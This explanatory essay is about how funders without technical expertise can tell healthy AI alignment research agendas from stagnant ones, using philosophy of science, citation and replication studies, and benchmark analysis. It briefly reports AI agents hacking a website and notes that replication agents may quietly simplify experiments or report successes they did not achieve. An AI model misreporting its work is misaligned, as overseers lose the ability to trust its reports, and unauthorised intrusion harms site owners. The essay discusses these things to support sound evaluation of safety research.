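# How funders without technical expertise can tell healthy alignment research agendas from stagnant ones

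## What a funder has to judge, and why it is hard from outside

AI alignment research is technical work that aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, describes the goal as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. Alignment is part of the wider field of AI safety, to which donors gave around $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In 2026 the field's largest funder expects to commit more than $1 billion. Most of the people in foundations and governments who direct this money cannot check the technical work themselves. They rely on signals anyone can observe, such as publications, benchmark scores and endorsements, which may or may not accompany good research.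 Whether these signals deserve trust is a question for metascience, the empirical study of how people do, fund and judge research.

A funder in effect backs an agenda, which is a line of research with a shared problem, shared methods and a stated reason why success would help. In interpretability, researchers study the inner workings of a trained model to find out which computations produce its behaviour, so that people could spot a dangerous aim before the model acts on it. In AI debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, in the hope that the judge can pick out the honest side even when the question is too hard to answer unaided. Agent foundations is mathematical and philosophical work on what goals, beliefs and decisions are. Its proponents think people must understand these before they can reliably align a very capable system. There are many other agendas,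 and when Open Philanthropy (the foundation now called Coefficient Giving) invited proposals in technical AI safety, its guide for applicants covered 21 research directions.

Funders give money to a team, which makes it harder to judge the agenda itself. A competent and likeable team can work for years on an agenda that has stopped making progress.

### Who decides, and over how much

Very few people decide which AI safety grants to make. Julian Hazell, in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide work full-time on investigating and recommending them. Hazell, who had just left such a job at Coefficient, describes this as a low-confidence estimate that took 20 minutes. A broader count that includes programme heads and advisers comes to 70 to 90. Even if the estimate is badly off, the amount per person is large. A billion dollars a year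 divided among 30 to 60 people is $17 million to $33 million each.

Most of that billion comes from Coefficient Giving, which was set up by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding as $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. (80,000 Hours, which gets most of its own funding from Coefficient, puts the 2025 figure at over $400 million, perhaps because it counts more kinds of work.) Decisions have sped up too. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman got an initial $10 million for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant ever, $160 million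 for a new alignment organisation called Resolution, took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of that, $52 million depends on hiring and on computing needs. Resolution's leader, Geoffrey Irving, proposed AI debate with colleagues in 2018, so Coefficient had years of work to look at, but six weeks leaves little time for anyone to repeat an experiment.

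According to 80,000 Hours, grantmakers mostly decide using some mix of personal heuristics, gut feeling, conversations with peers and the results of similar past grants. Hazell warns prospective grantmakers that the job favours breadth and that they will "have to defer a decent amount" to other people's judgement. A research background is only a partial help, because an expert in interpretability may be a layperson on agent foundations, and the same grantmaker often handles both.

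Smaller private funders include Longview Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Public money is modest by comparison. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK institute's Alignment Project has £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and made its first awards in February 2026, to 60 projects across eight countries.

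The big unknown is how much the new donors will give. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, valued the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts at about $144 billion at the 23 November closing price. Anthropic's seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their own shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but they can revoke those pledges. The value of all these commitments changes with the share price, and the money is for charity in general. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy,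 though Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stressed that this projection depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

Nobody knows what share of that $144 billion will reach alignment. 80,000 Hours guesses that all AI safety philanthropy up to mid-2026 came to less than $5 billion, so even 4% of the money would exceed that total.

### Healthy and stagnant agendas

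In a healthy agenda, later results build on earlier ones, survive independent checks, and settle questions or change practice. A stagnant agenda keeps producing output without those things happening. Papers, talks and new hires can make it look busy, which is why stagnation is hard to see from outside.

The definition draws on the work of two philosophers of science. In *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970), Imre Lakatos noted that scientists do not drop a theory the moment an experiment goes against it, and that they are often right not to. He described a research programme as having a hard core of assumptions that its members hold fixed, surrounded by a belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when results disappoint. Every programme makes such adjustments, but in a progressive one they lead to predictions of new facts, some of which come true.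 Edmond Halley, for example, used Newton's theory to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared in 1758, after his death. In a degenerating programme, the adjustments only explain failures away afterwards.

Suppose researchers on AI debate find that dishonest debaters keep fooling the judges. If they change the rules and correctly predict that judges will now do better on a type of question nobody has tried, Lakatos would call that progress. If they instead respond to every failure with a new reason why the experiment wasn't a fair test of debate, the programme is degenerating, however many papers it produces.

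Larry Laudan thought this too narrow. In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), he measured progress by problems solved, weighted by importance, minus the anomalies and conceptual difficulties that a theory leaves or creates. Because conceptual problems count alongside empirical ones, agent foundations work that clears up a contradiction in the idea of a rational agent can be progress even if it predicts nothing. Laudan also separated accepting a theory from pursuing it. A young line of work may have solved far fewer problems than its established rival and still deserve pursuit, because it is solving them faster. Funding is a form of pursuit, so a funder should care more about the recent rate of progress than about the total solved so far.

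The parts of the definition follow from this. Lakatos required each new version of a theory to account for the successes of the one before and to predict something that then checks out; hence results that build on earlier ones and survive checks. The checks have to be independent because a team that picks its own tests can quietly fit its claims to them. Settling questions is Laudan's criterion. Changing practice is an addition for a field that is half engineering, where a training method that developers take up may have solved a problem without predicting any new fact. (Adoption on its own is weaker evidence than it looks, since companies also adopt methods for commercial reasons.)

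A well-known weakness of the scheme is that it sets no time limit. Lakatos admitted that a degenerating programme can recover, and Paul Feyerabend objected that the standard is then no guide to action, because if it is reasonable to wait a little, it may be just as reasonable to wait a little longer. Lakatos would let stubborn scientists carry on at their own risk, but thought journals could refuse their papers and foundations could refuse them money. Funders must then set the time limit themselves, without guidance on how long it should be. Staged grants are one practical way to do this.

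### Why outside judgement is harder here than in medicine

A charity that funds cancer research may understand nothing about cell signalling, but it can wait for a trial to show whether patients who got the drug lived longer than those who got a placebo. Engineers can load a beam until it breaks. In both fields, outsiders can see the results of testing the thing itself, or something very like it.

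Much alignment research is for systems that may not exist yet. In *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, Anthropic's alignment team expects its work to matter in worlds that AI has already "radically transformed". Waiting to test a method on such systems is risky, because failure on a system far more capable than its overseers could be catastrophic. *AI Safety Isn’t So Unique* lists this as a reason safety work is hard to verify, even though the essay argues against the view that the field is wholly unlike other research.

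The gap between the models alignment researchers can test and the ones they worry about is narrower than it was a few years ago. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, over several days. Researchers trying to prevent such attacks can run their tests on systems in use today. But they cannot directly show that a method that works on today's models will work on much stronger ones, which is the whole point of many agendas.

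How much this matters depends on the kind of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. He asks whether humans could check alignment research done by AIs, but a funder faces much the same problem with research done by humans.

In "number-go-up" work, evaluators mainly check whether a clear metric improved. An alignment team might, for instance, reduce how often a model cheats on its tasks. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, evaluators make less clear-cut judgments, such as whether an experiment was good, whether the interpretation fits the other data, and what it predicts. They can check these with further experiments, and sometimes with mathematical proof. Much of alignment research is normal science, including most interpretability, and Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about judging it because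 physics and biology have a good record of reaching consensus. People can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. Carlsmith's standard examples are philosophy and futurism, where disagreements last for generations. Agent foundations is mostly conceptual research.

The picture is highly simplified, as Carlsmith says, since designing any decent experiment takes conceptual thought and a single agenda can contain all three kinds of work. It also describes how hard evaluation is for experts, and a funder faces different difficulties. Anyone can read a number off a chart, but it takes knowledge to tell whether the number measures the right thing. With normal science, an outsider cannot judge the experiment but can often rely on the experts' consensus. With conceptual work, there may be no consensus to rely on. Carlsmith reports that some people in the field consider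 conceptual research basically the only kind that matters, while others think it basically irrelevant.

### The wrong problem, and the slow start

A funder who sees all this might sensibly prefer work that is easy to evaluate. John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) attacks what happens when a whole field has that preference. It compares most alignment researchers to the drunk in the old joke who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under the streetlight, because that is where the light is. Wentworth charges that they work on tractable problems instead of the ones that stand between humanity and survival.

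Wentworth's main explanation is selection. In his example, two newcomers get small grants. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence people see has been tampered with. After a few months she has made no progress, and she leaves for another field. Bob works on debate and gets some toy results. He feels he is making progress, funders see something tangible, and they keep funding him. When this happens across a field, most of the researchers who remain are like Bob. Wentworth also offers a psychological explanation, in which researchers glimpse the hardest part of a problem, see no way to start on it, flinch, and rationalise doing something easier.

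The essay assumes its central charge is true and links to other posts for the argument. One later reviewer called the essay unhelpful on the whole, partly because they thought much so-called streetlighting is just sensibly prioritising tractable problems. Another found the selection and flinching stories insightful, but thought that researchers can also do great work by following their curiosity rather than aiming directly at the big problem. The selection story is more convincing than the charge it is meant to explain, because it depends only on the observation that funders can see output more easily than importance, not on any view about which problems matter. Wentworth concedes that under this model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones.

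An agenda's health is separate from its worth. Bob's agenda could be healthy, with each result building on the last, other teams confirming the results, and questions getting settled. If Wentworth is right, it would still be a waste. Evidence of health can't show whether Wentworth is right, so a funder also has to examine the agenda's stated reason why success would help, and ask people who disagree about it.

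A funder may also give up on good work because it starts slowly. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* describes a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, now a major training programme for alignment researchers. MATS started with a cohort of five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. But MATS is not itself a research agenda, and a chief executive's letter will naturally focus on grants that succeeded, so this example is weak evidence of how often slow starts lead to success.

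AI debate is a better case. In 2018 Irving and colleagues could test it only in toy form, with images of handwritten digits, because no AI system could yet argue a position in prose. Carlsmith counts such early proposals as conceptual work, and notes that some ideas of this kind became testable as models improved. A funder who demanded experimental results in 2019 would have been asking for something nobody could supply. A rough way to tell early work from stagnation is to ask what is missing. People at the start of an agenda can usually name it (a more capable model, a dataset, a proof) and say what they would do with it. In a stagnant agenda, the missing thing has often arrived and the questions are still open.

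### What a layperson can go on

A funder without technical expertise faces what the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), called the novice/2-expert problem. A novice has to decide which of two apparent experts to believe when they disagree. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence the novice might use.

- The arguments that the experts give for their own view and against the rival one. A novice often cannot assess the premises, but can notice who answers objections and who ducks them. The danger is that a smooth talker does well on this whether or not the talker is right.
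- Agreement from other experts. Endorsements and surveys of researchers supply this.
- Appraisals of the experts' competence by people in a position to judge it. Degrees and prizes belong here, and so does acceptance by a selective journal.
- The experts' interests and biases, such as a financial stake in the answer, or conflicts of interest among the people who endorse an agenda.
- Their track records.

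Goldman thought track records might be the best of these, because events can turn a claim that only experts could assess into one that anybody can check. A layperson cannot follow an astronomer's calculation of an eclipse, but can see whether the eclipse happens on the predicted day. An astronomer who gets many such predictions right has earned some trust on matters that laypeople can never check. Alignment has produced few claims so far that a layperson can check this way. Researchers can make short-range predictions about what next year's models will do, but there is no date on which a funder can safely check the most important claim, that a method will hold for far more capable systems.

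Goldman argued that a claim isn't always more likely to be true because more people agree with it, which people tend to forget when they count endorsements. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence, because they would have agreed even if the guru had been wrong.

### How much a signal is worth

Goldman's point about the guru applies to every signal. A signal is informative to the extent that how often it appears differs between healthy and stagnant agendas. The likelihood ratio is its frequency among healthy agendas divided by its frequency among stagnant ones.

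Suppose a funder thinks, before seeing any signal, that an agenda has a 40% chance of being healthy. Out of 100 such agendas, 40 would be healthy and 60 stagnant. Two signals each appear in 70% of the healthy agendas. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic works with others.

| | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy agendas that show it | 28 of 40 (70%) | 28 of 40 (70%) |
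| Stagnant agendas that show it | 30 of 60 (50%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.4 | 3.5 |
| Chance of health if it is present | 28 of 58, or 48% | 28 of 40, or 70% |
| Chance of health if it is absent | 12 of 42, or 29% | 12 of 60, or 20% |

The weak signal raises the funder's estimate that an agenda is healthy from 40% to 48%, which would rarely change a decision, while the strong one raises it to 70%. Healthy agendas show both signals equally often, so somebody who looked only at success stories could not tell which signal was stronger. The signals differ only in how often stagnant agendas show them, and people seldom write about stagnant agendas.

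The same result is quicker to calculate with odds. A 40% chance is odds of 2 to 3, and multiplying by 3.5 gives 7 to 3, or 70%. The result also depends on the starting point. A funder who began at 10% would reach only 28% on the strong signal.

A funder can also combine signals by multiplying. Two weak signals with a ratio of 1.4 each would together take the funder from 40% to about 57% if they are independent, meaning that among healthy agendas, and likewise among stagnant ones, showing one signal does not make the other more likely. Signals are often not independent. If a famous researcher's endorsement got the papers noticed, and that attention brought in the next endorsement, the funder has seen something closer to one weak signal twice and should stay near 48%.

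## Publications and citations

The easiest signals to collect are how many papers an agenda has produced and how often other papers cite them. A paper count measures output, and a citation count measures how often later authors found a paper worth mentioning, for whatever reason. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* argues that scientists choose what to cite mainly for its rhetorical use, to persuade readers that their own work is sound. Even Eugene Garfield, who created the Science Citation Index, said that citations reflect a source's utility, not its quality. The counts could still be good signals if they were much higher for healthy agendas than for stagnant ones.

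### Why counts mislead in alignment

Publication and citation counts miss a lot of alignment research because much of it never appears in a journal or at a conference. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) drew on a year of Twitter, every post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, and every alignment paper on arXiv, where scientists post papers before peer review. A large share of OpenAI's public safety work is in the 60-page "system cards" that it publishes with its models. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported its negative results on sparse autoencoders, a popular tool, in a progress update. The review leaves out the private Google Docs in which some ideas circulate and, by its own account, mostly misses early work that is hard to write up. A funder who looks only at a citation database will tend to overrate university groups,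 which need formal publications, and underrate everyone else.

Papers have also become easier to produce. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. AI tools contributed to the second doubling, which took two years compared with eight for the first. Submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category rose more than sixfold between 2024 and 2026, as 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Some of the new papers are "salami papers", produced by splitting one study into several papers.

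On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap. The blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies to whoever submits the paper, not every author, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. About 42,000 new papers still arrived that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). SocArXiv, a similar site for social science, had gone further by turning away most papers on AI topics for about three months from November 2025 to relieve its moderators, according to its director, Cohen (2026).

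An agenda that produced 20 papers in 2024 and 40 in 2026 has only grown as fast as arXiv as a whole. To keep its share of the AI category, it would have needed more than 120 papers in 2026. The bigger problem is that a stagnant team can now produce papers about as easily as a healthy one, so a high paper count is weaker evidence that an agenda is healthy.

### Citations and replication

Citations are harder to produce than papers because other people have to supply them. Whether they go to reliable work can be checked using replication, which means repeating a study, preferably with an independent team, to see whether the result holds. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) used three large replication projects that had repeated experiments from leading psychology journals, leading economics journals, and the general journals *Nature*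 and *Science*. They took 80 of the original papers and compared citations of those that replicated with citations of those that did not.

By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had, on average, 153 more citations each than those that replicated. (The paper's phrase "cited 153 times less" is easy to misread as a ratio.) The gap was about 16 citations a year, and it did not close after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations to the failed papers acknowledged the failure. Experts who bet on the outcomes beforehand predicted them well, and the papers they doubted were also cited more. The specialists evidently had information that an outsider could not have gotten from citation counts.

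The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. The estimated gap was largest for *Nature* and *Science*, while in the psychology project alone it was small and not statistically significant. Replicators usually repeated only one result per paper. The field may also correct itself slowly. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that failed to replicate and estimated that the published failure cut their citations by an average of 14%. High citation counts seem to be a poor guide to whether a result in these fields will hold up. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* likewise concluded that citations in psychology do not predict replicability. A funder therefore has no good reason to count high citations for or against an agenda.

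### Why old papers keep collecting citations

Another problem with citation counts is that they concentrate on already famous papers as a field publishes more papers per year. Chu and Evans (2021) found this pattern in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, which covers 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When electrical and electronic engineering published about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of the field's citations. At 100,000 papers a year, the top 1% received 16.7%, and the less-cited half's share fell from 43.7% to just above 20%.

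Chu and Evans propose two mechanisms. First, reviewers and readers who face too many papers cannot weigh each on its merits, so they place new work by its relation to papers they already know. Researchers respond by presenting their work as an extension of a famous paper, which adds to that paper's citations. Second, a good idea may fail to spread because too many others arrive before people have absorbed it. Chu and Evans compare this to sand falling on a pile. When grains fall one at a time, a single grain can eventually set off an avalanche across the whole pile, but when sand pours down, many small slides interfere with each other and none spreads far.

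Their figures fit this account. The estimated correlation between rankings of the 50 most-cited papers in consecutive years rises from 0.25 in a field with 1,000 papers a year to 0.74 in one with 100,000, where 1 would mean an identical order. In small fields, papers that reached the top 0.1% took a median of about nine years. In the largest fields, the few that got there took less than a year, too little time for readers to have found them gradually through other papers' references.

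The data cannot prove that size causes any of this. Chu and Evans's *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science* discusses the main rival explanation, that fields settle on a canon as they mature and then grow because of it, and still reports an effect of size after allowing for time. Alignment is a small field, but many of its papers compete for readers in machine learning, which is huge. A founding paper may therefore gather hundreds of citations every year only because everybody mentions it in their first paragraph, and good work on a new agenda may go uncited because nobody has had time to read it.

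### The disruptiveness index

One attempt to get more out of citations is an index of disruptiveness. It tries to measure whether a paper sent its field in a new direction, on the theory that later authors will then cite the paper and stop citing what came before it. To calculate it, sort the papers published in, say, the next five years into those that cite the paper but none of its references (F), those that cite both (B), and those that cite only its references (R). The score is

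(F − B) / (F + B + R)

and runs from −1 to 1. With 6 papers in F, 2 in B and 12 in R, the score is 4/20, or 0.2.

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk applied the index to 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents, and reported in *Nature* that science had become much less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. The claim reached Congressional hearings and White House speeches. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024) found that a bug in charting software had hidden 972,161 papers with a perfect score of 1 from the published charts. Most perfect scores came from papers with no references on record. B and R are both zero for such a paper, so a single later citation gives it a score of 1. When Holst and colleagues looked up 100 of these papers, they found that 93 did have references,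 which the database had lost. Such gaps were more common in older records, and when they removed papers with a perfect score, the decline for papers almost disappeared.

Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the decline still appears in the critics' own statistical model and is about as large as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one. They also found that a fifth of the critics' main sample was not research. That fifth included 456 *For Dummies* guides, which cite no other work. *Nature* published the critique and the reply in August 2026, almost three years after the critics first submitted, according to their university, VUB. By then the critique had a milder title, which said only that faulty data "can partially drive" the decline. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), a team that includes the three original authors, count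 105 studies of the question and say that most point to a decline. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* called the matter moot.

Whoever is right about the trend, the index is unsuitable for judging an agenda. It gives a perfect score to anything whose references are missing, and databases are likely to handle forum posts and company web pages badly. It also needs years of later citations. Worst of all, the score falls when an agenda is healthy, because later results build on earlier ones and subsequent papers cite both together. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) summarises a study by Jens Newig and colleagues which found that high scores in social science mostly reflect noise, such as relabelled ideas and missing citations.

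### A busy field with nothing in it

Research on "candidate genes" for depression shows that a field can thrive by the usual counts while making little progress. Researchers would pick a gene with a plausible biological link to depression, often one involved in the brain chemical serotonin, and check whether people with depression were more likely to carry a particular version of it. When the review *The Genetics of Major Depression* searched for articles on genetic associations with the illness in 2013, it got more than 1,500 hits. Researchers had tested almost 200 genes, many of them in several groups.

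In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, Border and colleagues (2019) tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied at least ten times each for links to depression, using samples of 62,138 to 443,264 people. As a group, these genes were no more associated with depression than other genes were. Earlier studies had often reported large effects in samples orders of magnitude smaller, and Border and colleagues concluded that most of the reported associations were probably false positives. It was reasonable to look for genetic causes, since depression is partly heritable. But a great many variants contribute, each with a minuscule effect, as the senior author Matthew Keller explained in the University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist?* (2019). The earlier studies' samples were too small to detect such effects reliably.

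There were warnings before 2019. The 2013 review noted that few groups agreed with each other, and that pooling the studies of 26 genes had produced a significant result for only seven. *Association study of six candidate genes with major depressive disorder*, which tested patients in Pakistan, found no link between the six genes and the illness. It still recommended studying them in more detail, a habit Lakatos would probably have seen as a sign of a degenerating research programme.

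An outsider could also have noticed that a typical candidate-gene study cited earlier studies to explain why the gene was interesting, but its design would have been much the same whether or not those studies were right. Hundreds of papers could accumulate this way without any of them relying on another's findings.

### Tracing what later papers use

Reading about ten papers to check whether later work depends on earlier work is better than counting publications or citations. The funder should choose the papers, because a team will offer its best. A reasonable sample has two or three papers that the team considers foundational and the rest drawn at random from the full list, including forum posts, with some from the past year. A later paper depends on an earlier one it cites if more than its introduction would have to change had the earlier one turned out to be wrong or never existed.

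Much of this takes patience more than expertise. Citations in an introduction are usually background, while citations for a borrowed dataset, theorem or training method generally appear where the authors describe what they did. A graduate student could do the first pass in a few days, or an AI model in minutes, and the funder can then ask the team about doubtful cases.

Here is an invented example, an agenda on AI debate with its papers in order of publication.

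| Paper | Cites | Uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposes rules for debates | none | none |
| 2. Publishes test questions with known answers | 1 | none |
| 3. Finds that judges do better with debate than without | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 4. Finds a trick that lets dishonest debaters win | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| 5. Changes the rules to block the trick | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2, 4 |
| 6. Surveys the agenda | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | none |
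| 7. Tries its own version on medical questions | 1, 3 | none |
| 8. Tries its own version on legal questions | 1, 3, 7 | none |
| 9. Argues that regulators should care about debate | 1, 3 | none |
| 10. Tests the new rules with much stronger debaters | 1, 3, 5 | 5 |

The papers cite each other 25 times, but only 7 of those citations are for results that the later paper uses. Paper 3 is cited seven times, but no later paper uses it. Paper 4 is cited only twice, but it reports a flaw that paper 5 fixes, and paper 10 tests the fix under harder conditions. An outsider can recognize that sequence as progress. Without paper 10, the agenda would look worrying, because no paper after paper 5 would have used an earlier result, even though later papers kept citing earlier ones.

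The argument for tracing comes from the definition of a healthy agenda, and the procedure itself has no track record. It can mislead funders because ten papers are a small sample and researchers sometimes use a result without citing it. If teams learn that funders look for use of earlier results, they will start adding some for show. Tracing alone also won't reveal whether a long series of papers builds on a first result that was false.

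### Paying for replication

That is the reason to spend part of the money on replicating the two or three results on which the rest depends. The trace helps to find them. In the example, one is paper 5, because the newest work builds on it. Another is paper 3. No later paper uses it, but its claim that debate helps judges is the agenda's reason for existing, and nobody in the table has checked that claim.

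Researchers seldom replicate results unprompted, even famous ones. Of 89 highly cited clinical studies that met the criteria of *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)*, only 24 had a replication that the reviewers could use. *Replication marketplaces would help science to become more self-correcting* describes replications as very rare in the behavioural sciences too. Original work brings researchers more credit, so a funder who wants a replication normally has to pay for it.

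A funder commissioning a replication should choose a team with no stake in the agenda, pay it the same whatever it finds, and have the team and the original researchers agree in writing beforehand on what would count as success. The team should also check whether the simpler method used for comparison was a strong one, since machine-learning papers often use a weak one. The cheapest check is to rerun the original code, which catches errors and selective reporting. Rebuilding the experiment from the written description costs more and shows whether the result depends on a detail the paper omits. Repeating the experiment on a different model costs even more, but is often the most useful check for alignment, where researchers hope methods will carry over to new systems.

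AI agents are making all of this cheaper. In CORE-Bench, a test from Princeton researchers, an agent gets a paper's code and data and must reproduce the results. In December 2025 its developers reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 95% on the hardest version, after they corrected grading errors. The best agent of 2024 had scored 21%. Rebuilding a paper from scratch is harder. *PaperBench* (2025), by Starace and colleagues at OpenAI, tested agents on replicating 20 machine-learning papers without the original code, using grading rubrics that the papers' authors had helped to write. The best agent scored 21%. On three of the papers, people who had or were studying for machine-learning PhDs scored 41% after 48 hours of work, while the best model tested on those three scored 27%.

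Much stronger models have come out since, so the *PaperBench* scores now far understate what agents can do. The cost was already modest. Starace and colleagues put model fees at about $400 per attempt, so five attempts at each of three papers would cost about $6,000. The remaining large expenses are a specialist to review the agent's work and computing power for results that involve large training runs. The specialist is needed because an agent can simplify an experiment without saying so, or report a success that it did not achieve.

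An agent's success at reproducing a result is stronger evidence than its failure. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent reproduces 60% of sound results and wrongly appears to reproduce 10% of false ones. Success then has a likelihood ratio of 6, so a funder who thought a result was 50% likely to be sound would raise that to 86%. Failure has a ratio of 40 to 90, or about 0.44, and would lower the funder's estimate only to 31%, because the agent often fails on sound results too. It makes sense to let agents try first and save human replicators for the results the agents could not reproduce.

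### Early and theoretical work

A new agenda may have only two papers, and a theoretical one may go years between results, which leaves little to trace and perhaps no experiment to repeat. A funder who insisted on both procedures would tend to favour large, established, experimental agendas, the bias Wentworth complained of.

The objection is right that the procedures reveal almost nothing about an agenda with two papers, because healthy and stagnant agendas would both have a short trace at that age. The funder should keep the starting estimate, and shouldn't mark down the first paper in a line of research for using no earlier work. Park and colleagues point out that some foundational papers cite none, including Dennis Gabor's on holography and Leo Kanner's on autism.

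Before a young project has many publications, a funder can find some of the same evidence in its notes, failed attempts and abandoned drafts, and can ask whether this month's plan depends on something the researchers learned last month. If a team spent half a year on an idea, found out why it fails and can explain how that changed the next attempt, its work is already building on itself. If those six months made no difference to the plan, the team has a problem that publishing more papers won't fix.

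It is often easier to see whether later work uses a result in mathematics than in experimental research, because mathematicians have to state which earlier theorems a proof relies on. In place of replication, a funder can pay a mathematician from outside the agenda to check the central proof, or have the proof put into a form that a computer can verify. Either check can show that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but only people who understand the arguments can judge whether those assumptions describe any real AI system.

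## Benchmark results

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use it to compare AI models or training methods. GSM8K, for example, is a set of grade-school maths problems in which a model earns a point when its final answer exactly matches the correct one. Researchers treat the total as a measure of mathematical reasoning. Alignment researchers have built similar tests for honesty, flattery, resistance to misuse and much else.

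Benchmark scores are useful to funders because, unlike paper counts, they depend on what a model did, and a layperson can use them to compare two teams whose papers are equally hard to understand. The difficulty with such "number-go-up" work, as Carlsmith calls it, is knowing whether the number measures the right thing. A funder can learn a good deal about that by asking five questions of any team that reports a score.

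### Does the score merely rise with general capability?

A bigger model trained on more data gets better at nearly everything, including many tests that researchers describe as safety tests. People can therefore present a gain in general AI capability as a gain in safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) named this practice and measured how far existing benchmarks allow it. Its method has three steps.

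1. Run a set of models on ordinary capability tests. Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 tests, on subjects such as maths, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test to have the same average and spread, so that no test would dominate.
2. Combine the results into one capability score per model. The weights come from principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum on which the models differ most. When models that do well on one test also do well on the others, the result is close to a plain average. This single score captured about 71% of the variation in the results.
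3. Rank the models by capability score, rank them again by their scores on a safety benchmark, and calculate the Spearman correlation between the rankings. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

For n models without ties, the Spearman correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks. With six models, this simplifies to 1 − (sum of d²)/35. Here is an invented example, with ranks in brackets and 6 as the highest.

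| Model | Capability score | Truthfulness quiz | Jailbreaks resisted | Heads in 20 coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3.1 (1) | 41% (2) | 62% (4) | 9 (3) |
| B | −1.8 (2) | 38% (1) | 48% (2) | 12 (5) |
| C | −0.4 (3) | 52% (3) | 81% (6) | 6 (1) |
| D | 0.7 (4) | 66% (5) | 35% (1) | 14 (6) |
| E | 1.6 (5) | 61% (4) | 74% (5) | 8 (2) |
| F | 3.0 (6) | 79% (6) | 55% (3) | 10 (4) |
| Sum of d² | | 4 | 36 | 34 |
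| Correlation with capability | | 0.89 | −0.03 | 0.03 |

The truthfulness quiz puts the models in almost the same order as the capability tests, so a team could raise its score just by using a stronger model. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training) is unrelated to capability in this example, but so are the coin tosses, which measure nothing. A low correlation rules out one way of being misled, but, as Ren and colleagues stress, it does not show that a benchmark is any good.

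These are some of their results for real benchmarks. They arranged every score so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 0.79 |
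| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 0.78 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 0.33 |
| RMS calibration error | Matching confidence to accuracy | 0.20 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreaks that people wrote | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
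| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

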